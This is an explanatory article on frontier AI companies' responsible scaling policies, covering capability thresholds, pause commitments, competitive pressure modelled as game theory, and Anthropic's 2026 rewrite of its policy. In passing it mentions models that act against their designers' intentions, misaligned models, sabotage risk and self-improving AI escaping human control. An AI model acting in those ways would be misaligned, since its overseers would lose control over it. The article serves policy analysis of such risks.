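# Objections to responsible scaling policies, and the replies to them

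## What responsible scaling policies are and what they were meant to do

A responsible scaling policy is a published document in which an AI company names levels of dangerous capability that its models might reach and lists the safeguards it will have in place when they do. Scaling here means any increase in what AI systems can do, whether from larger models or from better tools, prompts and fine-tuning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy in September 2023. Other companies call theirs a preparedness framework or a frontier safety framework. The most closely watched policies come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability. The policies began as voluntary promises, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis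 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

The policies deal mainly with catastrophic risk. When Anthropic (2023) introduced its policy, it defined this as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, either because people misuse it (terrorists who want a biological weapon, for instance) or because it acts on its own against its designers' intentions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses broader wording that covers "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic attaches no number of deaths or dollars to that definition, but it describes one of its weapons thresholds in terms of events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

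METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that three dangers recur across the industry. These are AI that helps with biological weapons, AI that helps with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The last is dangerous indirectly, because it could speed up progress so much that the other threats arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

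### The if-then structure

Each policy centres on a conditional promise. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an "if-then" commitment: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, then the developer will apply certain protections.

A company that follows such a policy tests its model and compares the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, protection against theft, and monitoring. If the model has reached the threshold, the company goes ahead only if the matching safeguards are ready. The promise to stop otherwise is called the pause commitment. It can mean holding back a release or halting the training of more capable models, which are very different steps.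 In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That same month its chief executive, Amodei, called a pause in AI development itself infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The general blueprint is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR asked for five components. "Limits" are the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue, and "protections" are the safeguards a company needs to stay within them. "Evaluation" is the procedures for catching early warning signs, and "response" is the readiness to pause. "Accountability" lets outsiders check whether the company is keeping its commitments and prevents it from changing the policy hastily or secretly.

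A careless test can miss an ability that a determined user would find, so companies try to draw out the most a model can do during testing, which they call elicitation. They also need a safety buffer, a margin between the capability level that triggers an alert and the level that is dangerous. Google DeepMind, for example, uses "early warning evaluations" with their own alert thresholds.

### One case: a novice and a biological weapon

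Biological weapons are the standard example. METR wrote in 2023 that a person with enough expertise could probably already build a dangerous one. The worry was that a language model would make that expertise widely available by guiding a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work.

Anthropic's threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. OpenAI has a similar threshold for novices, but specifies that the help must be meaningful compared with the tools available in 2021.

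A company cannot check whether a new model crosses this line by letting volunteers build a weapon, so it relies on substitute tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices with a task. METR reports that Anthropic also tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered a public set of questions about laboratory biology.

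If the model is over the line, users may talk it into helping them, and thieves may steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it with no restrictions. In METR's illustration, a developer that could not stop users from getting help with weapons would not deploy the model, even inside the company. A developer that could not protect the weights would secure them as well as possible and build no more models with such abilities until its security had improved. A developer that had solved both problems could keep selling the model, which mattered to METR because the same knowledge of biology is likely to be valuable in medical research.

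Anthropic's own safeguards at this threshold include classifiers that filter out dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, and it has security controls against theft. It recommends that the whole industry be able to make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee that it will.

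Real test results have tended to be less clear than the example suggests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025) that during 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, and it calls for safeguards while a model is still in development. In each case, the company acted because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. This is more cautious than waiting for proof of danger, but it leaves much to the company's judgement,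 because the company has to decide when a reassuring argument is no longer good enough.

### Origin and spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the idea in 2023. It credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September, a week before METR publicly explained the idea, and acknowledged that ARC Evals had originated the approach.

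Anthropic loosely modelled the first version of its policy on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. A program that only plays chess would be at AI Safety Level 1. The company placed its own models of the time at Level 2, which covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but whose abilities were still too unreliable to be useful or offered nothing a search engine could not. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left Level 4 undefined and promised to write it before any model reached Level 3. The policy "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety work.

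OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published the first version of *The Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their documents.

| Company | Policy | First version | Later version | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Capability thresholds |
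| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 2 (15 April 2025) | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Critical Capability Levels |

The idea became an international norm in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. They agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Four more companies signed later.

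By December 2025 twelve of these twenty had published a policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six others had published none, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, while IBM and Samsung had issued documents that METR did not count. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies, reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published framework, and its reviewers urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

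Counting all twelve documents as responsible scaling policies is also generous, since METR found capability thresholds in only nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework deals with matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs, which fall far short of what Anthropic means by catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute found that, since METR's count, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally by mid-2026.

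### What the policies were for

Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original proposal, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. When the new version appeared in February 2026, he looked back and named three goals.

The first was pressure to build safeguards. He hoped that a company that had publicly called it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without specific protections would try very hard to have those protections in time. In his view this does not require an unbreakable promise, because companies dislike the embarrassment of missing a standard they have set for themselves. METR had made a related point in 2023, that writing such a policy requires a developer to move from general statements about caution to specifics: which abilities it could not handle safely today, what it would need to handle them, and which tests and protections are therefore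 most urgent.

The second goal was a trial run for regulation. Companies can draft, test and revise a policy faster than a legislature can pass a law, and a measure that several companies already use is easier to require of everyone. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and the companies would learn from using them. Regulators could later draw on the tested practices and hire the people who had run them. METR expected outsiders to want higher standards than the companies had chosen. It also wrote that voluntary commitments would probably be insufficient and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. It had edited this passage in October 2023 after some readers worried that it would be taken to mean the opposite.

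Karnofsky's third goal was a shared understanding of the risks. Companies would connect their tests to specific ways a catastrophe might happen, and it would become common knowledge whether AI systems were getting dangerous. METR similarly hoped that people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could both support a policy that made further scaling depend on test results.

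According to Karnofsky, a substantial voluntary pause without regulation behind it was not a core goal. He thought a few companies with a long lead might slow down somewhat, but the other goals did not depend on this. METR's 2023 text gives him some support, because it suggested an escape clause that would let a company relax its promises if competitors proceeded without similar safeguards. The company would first have to exhaust the alternatives, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

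Other documents gave the pause more prominence. METR raised the possibility of an indefinite pause if AI ever became capable of causing human extinction. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Readers therefore had good reason to think the pause was the main point, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He was also writing in retrospect, to defend a revision that removed the unilateral pause commitment. Still, the first two goals are clear in METR's 2023 text, and the third is there too, though less distinctly.

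The two accounts can be reconciled if the pause is a means to the first goal. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the prospect of having to stop would push it to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". If so, the pressure depends at least partly on whether people inside the company believe it would stop. Karnofsky replies that the fear of embarrassment creates enough pressure, which is a claim about how companies behave.

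The goals are worth distinguishing because an objection may undermine one without undermining the others. If no company will ever pause alone, anyone counting on these policies to halt a dangerous project loses the main reason for relying on them, but legislators can still borrow the thresholds and testing procedures. If companies interpret their own test results too favorably, this does the most damage to the shared understanding of risk, while the filters and security controls they have built still work. The objection that the policies delay regulation could be correct even if every company kept all its promises.

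The main objections are these:

- Competition will push companies to weaken or break their promises when keeping them becomes expensive.
- The capability thresholds are too vague to show when a company has to act.
- The safety buffers are too narrow for the speed at which models improve.
- The policies permit more risk than the public would accept.
- The company that profits from a model also judges whether it is safe.
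- Voluntary policies may delay or displace stronger rules.

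## Why competition might defeat a voluntary promise

A company that stops while its competitors carry on may lose customers, revenue and its technical lead. Critics argued from the start that no company would accept such losses for long, whatever it had promised. Wasil (2023), in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, made this argument soon after Anthropic published its policy. He imagined a Company A that needs two years to work out how to control its newest system and fears that Company B is only two months behind. If A waits, B catches up after two months and then has 22 months to pull ahead. A will therefore be under pressure to violate its policy and keep scaling.

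The argument has four premises:

1. Keeping the promise costs most when it matters most.
2. The promise does not bind rivals.
3. The company can rewrite the promise.
4. Nobody outside the company can penalise a breach.

Wasil concluded that companies will break their policies if they fear that an irresponsible competitor might win. Stelling, Murray and colleagues later scored twelve companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and found that most companies lacked the independent oversight that helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety in those industries. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* publicised a statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it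 first".

### What it costs to stop

A model that crosses a capability threshold is likely to be its maker's best, and so the one customers would pay most for. A company gives up the most by holding back a model that can do AI research, because such a model also speeds up work on its successors. These models also need the safeguards that are hardest to build. For a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic's 2025 policy required protection against theft by non-state groups and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. For a model that could dramatically speed up scaling, it required at least protection against theft by states.

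A company can reply that it will have the safeguards ready in time and so never need to stop. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models during the pause. Events at the lower thresholds have supported the claim that safeguards can be ready in time. The companies that in 2025 could no longer rule out that their models would help with biological weapons added safeguards and went on releasing models, because they knew how to build filters and tighten security. But nobody knows how long it would take to show that a model able to automate research has no harmful goals, so even an early start may not be enough.

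Anthropic's finances in 2026 show how much a long pause would now put at risk. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its first public sale of shares, at $83 each. The sale raised about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and its direct competitor Google. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the price was above the expected range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

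Anthropic has committed to spending several times what it raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. In November, Fortune reported a total of about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate, covering the total would take about 13 years of sales. Unless the commitments are spread over a very long period, the company has to keep growing quickly to meet them.

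It does have the cash to survive a short pause, since Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the share sale. The larger danger is that customers would leave. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, and that the best models are nearly interchangeable. A company that misses one generation of models may therefore have little to sell at a good price. Competitors can also raise a great deal of money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

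Anthropic has similarly warned investors about falling behind. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, its prospectus describes a business plan centred on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the same document warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Anthropic's business therefore depends on an ability that its own policy treats as among the most dangerous.

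Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from shareholders who would object to a pause. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public mission. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, so they could refuse investors who demanded that the company resume. But Amodei believes that Anthropic has more influence on the whole industry's safety when it leads, which gives even a founder who does not care about profit a motive to keep up.

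### Whether rivals follow a good example

A policy binds only the company that adopts it, and several Chinese developers had published none by mid-2026. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. His answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

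OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies within eight months of Anthropic's. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Anthropic's example, because the British government was asking companies for such policies at the same time. Four companies have also moved together in the opposite direction, by retreating from their pause pledges.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to the frontier to set an example also induces its competitors to race. Amodei concedes that although the strategy works best for the leading company, being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a safety practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

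Even if Amodei is right about recruitment, his mechanism favours practices that benefit a company, for example by attracting better staff or making customers more trusting. A company would lose far more from a two-year pause than it could gain in these ways. The Race to the Top therefore explains well why companies copy each other's tests and published reports, but it is a weak reason to expect them to copy a long pause.

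### Rewriting the promise, or breaking it

A company that finds its promise too burdensome can replace it instead of breaking it. Anthropic's first policy required only board approval and publication for a change, and in 2026 the company revised its policy to withdraw its commitment to pause. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments too, without clear justification. Most policies also leave companies enough discretion to avoid a pause without revising the policy. Companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for halting development, and often do not specify who makes the final decision.

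There is a good case for letting companies revise their policies. The people who drafted them were guessing at the right tests and safeguards for models that did not yet exist, and a rule they could not correct might force a pointless pause or permit a dangerous release. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision fixes a mistake or weakens the commitment. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons. This would help, but a company under competitive pressure can usually find an acceptable-sounding reason to weaken its policy.

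As a further check, a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the company's directors. This could matter if the founders wanted to abandon a safeguard for commercial reasons. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

The law has so far added little to the penalty for breaking a policy. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own policy, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Most of the penalty has to come from people whose opinion the company values. Karnofsky relies on companies' dislike of embarrassment, which employees can cause. On 9 September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, public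 attention to the danger surged, and the heads of frontier companies added to it by calling for a slowdown.

Investors have been harder to persuade. The Center for AI Safety's statement, which more than 1,000 people have signed, including Nobel laureates, appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the sale was still the largest public offering in history. The sale is weak evidence about how markets would treat a broken promise, because Anthropic set its price the day the statement came out and investors had almost no time to react. But it does suggest that buyers who had already read about existential risk in the prospectus did not expect that risk to hurt their returns.

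### A two-company example

The premises show that a company will be under pressure to give up its promise. Whether it does depends on how much it gains by proceeding. The following example makes this precise with invented numbers.

Two companies decide at the same time whether to pause or proceed. The table gives one company's payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
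| Company proceeds | 4 | 1 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by pausing. If the rival proceeds, the company gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by pausing. Proceeding is better by 1 in either case, so both companies proceed and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Reassuring the company about its rival does not help here, because it would gain by proceeding even if it were certain that the rival would pause. A penalty on proceeding makes pausing the better choice only if it is above 1. With a penalty of 0.5, proceeding still comes out ahead by 0.5.

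Now suppose that proceeding alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the company's leaders fear what an unsafe model would do even if they built it themselves. The best choice now depends on what the rival is likely to do. Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses. On average, pausing is worth 3*q* and proceeding is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q*. Pausing is at least as good when 3*q* ≥ 1 + *q*, which means the rival is at least 50% likely to pause.

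In this version, which game theorists call an assurance game, trustworthy information about the rival can be enough to get both companies to pause. Neither has a reason to proceed if it is confident that the other will pause. But if each expects the other to proceed, both will, even though both would prefer to pause together. Small penalties also help. With a penalty of 0.5 on proceeding, each company would need to be only 25% confident that the other will pause, rather than 50%.

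### Which version fits the industry

Public statements don't show whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Companies in an assurance game would say this, but so would companies in a prisoner's dilemma, since each prefers the payoff when everyone slows down (3) to the payoff when no one does (1). To tell the two apart, we would need to see how a company behaves when it is confident that its rivals have stopped, and nobody has seen this yet.

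Some leaders seem closer to the assurance game. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone who believes this should see less value in winning with an unsafe model. Mowshowitz also read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, which is what a company would want if it was willing to pause but afraid to do so alone.

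However, the prisoner's dilemma seems a better description for AI that automates research. If a small lead can grow into a large one, a company gains most by proceeding while the others wait. Its leaders are even more tempted to proceed if they believe they would handle the technology more carefully than anyone else.

In late November Anthropic took a step that neither version predicts. It announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). It would also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model in research to improve future ones. OpenAI responded within hours with two safety principles for the whole industry. But Anthropic had not made its steps conditional on a matching pause, even though in the example a company that pauses alone gets 0 when it could have had 1.

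The most likely explanation is that a short pause hurts a company much less than the example assumes. According to the essay on Schneier's website, Chinese and open-source developers trail the leaders by a few months, so a six-week delay would not necessarily let them catch up, though Google and OpenAI are closer. Wasil's two-year pause would last far longer than any company's lead. Amodei wants regulators to begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying on its own. A company may well keep a voluntary promise when the delay is a matter of weeks but break it when the safeguards take years.

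The real industry also has more than two companies, which makes assurance harder. Suppose a company in the second version of the example has five rivals, and pausing is worthwhile only if all of them pause. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to pause for there to be a 50% chance that all five do. The company also needs a way to check that rivals have paused, since one could announce a pause and keep training in private. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could help. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar steps across the industry.

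A large enough penalty works in both versions of the example, while assurance works only in the second, so penalties are safer for a government that cannot tell which version it faces. But a government can penalise only the companies within its jurisdiction, and those companies will still want to know what the others are doing.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several companies' policies include an escape clause of the kind METR suggested, and these clauses differ a good deal in how much they require.

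| Policy | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal (2023) | Competitors proceed without similar safeguards and the company has exhausted the alternatives | Continue scaling | Tell employees, the board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and make the case publicly where possible |
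| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | OpenAI confirms that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | Announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than that developer |
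| Google DeepMind, version 2 (2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its recommended safeguards | None in the clause itself |

Wasil wrote in 2023 that both METR and Anthropic allowed companies to break their policies because of irresponsible competitors. This was accurate for METR's proposal but overstated the exception in Anthropic's first version, which was for something closer to a wartime emergency than to a commercial rival. The criticism would have been accurate a year later, when Anthropic's second version covered any frontier developer and let the company respond before a rival had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point, because OpenAI must confirm what the other developer has done before responding.

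Meta went further in its 2025 framework by making the comparison part of the threshold. A model reached the highest level of concern only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe Meta had listed, so a model that offered no more help than existing ones would not qualify.

The case for such clauses starts from marginal risk, the risk that a company's models add to the risk from other companies' models. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, one company's filters prevent little harm, and its customers lose useful services. A pause by the most careful developers could also leave the least careful ones at the frontier, with more of the customers and talented staff. A promise to stop regardless of what anyone else does may also not be believable. A company that explains in advance when its promise lapses is more honest, and if it has to announce that it is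 using the clause, it gives governments a clear warning.

Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can fall together under policies that measure risk relative to competitors. Suppose two careful companies have safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and a careless one releases a similar model with safeguards worth 4. Under a rule like OpenAI's, each careful company may drop to just above 4 if it judges that this adds little to the overall risk. If the careless company later drops to 2, the others may follow. OpenAI's rule requires it to stay more protective than the other developer, so the least careful company determines the minimum. A company that wants to use the rule also has to judge how good its rival's safeguards are, usually with limited information and an interest in finding them poor.

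The marginal argument is strongest for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one unprotected model and a second adds little danger. It is much weaker for loss of control, because every unsafe model is a separate source of danger. If five companies each run an independent 2% risk of losing control of a model, there is an almost 10% chance that at least one of them will. Each adds only about two percentage points to the total, but its rivals' recklessness doesn't make its own model any safer. An escape clause that covers both kinds of danger on the same terms, as Anthropic's second version did, therefore allows more than the argument can justify.

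## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, a promise that an escape clause had already qualified. The episode is a good test of the argument from competition because Anthropic explained its reasons at length and its critics answered in detail.

### What changed

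*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to contain Anthropic's promise "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company instead made recommendations for the whole industry and said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic had specified what a pause would involve only for its Level 3 safeguards, the filters and security controls it uses against biological weapons. If a model needed these and they were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model from users or delete its weights. It would also stop training any new model that had become as capable as the one it could not yet secure. Anthropic put the Level 3 safeguards in place in May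 2025, after which these rules were unlikely to stop much training or deployment. For Level 4, it had promised only to describe the safeguards before it trained or released a model that needed them. A pause at Level 4 followed only from the general commitment, which is why Karnofsky calls the promise "implied".

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it lacks the required safeguards | Anthropic delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
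| Protection against theft by states | Required for a model that dramatically speeds up scaling | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Level 3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Written case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Required for a model that can replace an entry-level researcher | A similar argument recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
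| Public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when a model is released | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some models in internal use |
| Plans for future safeguards | Level 4 still to be defined | A published roadmap of non-binding goals |

GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

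A Risk Report must estimate the total risk remaining after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead in a dangerous situation partly because its rivals' models are no safer, it must also compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the trust that elects most of its directors must approve the report if this comparison is a major part of the argument. The old escape clause required less documentation but more action, since it committed Anthropic to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

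The roadmap covers security, alignment, misuse safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public and to try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it. Anthropic (2026) reported in its April log of policy updates that it had already met two goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These are modest achievements, since launching a project is much easier than making it succeed. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed ones.

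### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

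Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that a situation forcing it to choose between pausing and falling behind "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice soon.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account of the rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the Level 4 thresholds within two years. Most people understood Level 4 to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet this requirement in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

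In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) supported this with a report from RAND, a research institute that ranks the security of model weights on a scale. RAND considers its Level 5, which should stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". But GovAI equates the standard that Anthropic withdrew with RAND's Level 4, so the quotation does not show that Anthropic's stated minimum was out of reach. Anthropic had, however, warned in version 2.2 that a model able to speed up scaling dramatically might need more than this minimum.

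A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed other companies and governments enough to make them act. Karnofsky replies that there is a wide gap between being unable to show that risk is low and being able to show that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that its models' biological weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

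A company that paused on entering the gap would therefore be asking others to stop without being able to show them why. Karnofsky thinks the company would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He also argues that a company can propose a truce more credibly when it is winning.

This is a good reason to doubt that a lone pause in early 2026 would have persuaded anyone. But it also means that a company that waits for convincing evidence may run a serious risk for years before pausing. Version 2.2 had put the burden of proof on the company. That rule is hardest on the company when the evidence is unclear, which is also when it gives the most protection.

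The political part of Karnofsky's argument soon became dated. He was writing about "today's political environment", and within seven months the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both publicly saying that development needed to slow down. He had allowed for this, writing that pausing alone could become a good idea and that he had a private document describing when. He would not turn that document into a commitment because he did not trust himself to specify the right conditions in advance.

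Karnofsky also denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He says some of those close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, not a warning. This doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because a player in one would also take advantage of a rival's pause. The companies are in one only if they would prefer everyone stopping to everyone racing. Karnofsky does not think of the race as a coordination problem, which suggests he believes some of them would rather race. If so, reassurance about Anthropic's conduct would not get them to pause, and governments would have to force them.

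### The temptation to deny a threshold

Karnofsky's second main reason is that attaching a severe consequence to a judgement distorts that judgement. If Anthropic had declared a model to be over one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required it to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

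Two weeks before it released version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause, because the required security was in place, but Anthropic would have had to write a case about misaligned models. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

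Karnofsky's testimony is unusually valuable because he describes a weakness in his own employer's judgement. It supports what critics had long said about companies that assess themselves. His solution is to reduce the consequences of an honest answer, so that a Risk Report can simply describe the risk. But a company that can admit to a high risk and carry on informs the public without protecting it. Another solution would be to keep the consequence and have someone outside the company make the judgement. Anthropic has moved towards outside review, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to proceed.

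The new version still leaves Anthropic some temptation to deny that a model has crossed its automated research threshold, because declaring it may require a delay under the company's commitments about competitors. The temptation should be weaker than before, since these commitments apply less often.

### Whether softer goals still motivate a company

A promise to pause was also supposed to make a company prepare its safeguards in time. Karnofsky believes it did so for Level 3. Filters against questions about biological weapons required work from many teams with other priorities, who had to build the filters into the product, keep their running costs down, handle customer complaints and coordinate with partners who also sell the models. He doubts Anthropic would have achieved the same resistance to misuse without something very like its policy.

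Level 4 had no such effect. Its requirements were so distant that the company could either try measures that were unlikely to succeed or improve its security gradually and hope it would not need to meet them soon. Karnofsky concludes that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for a world record.

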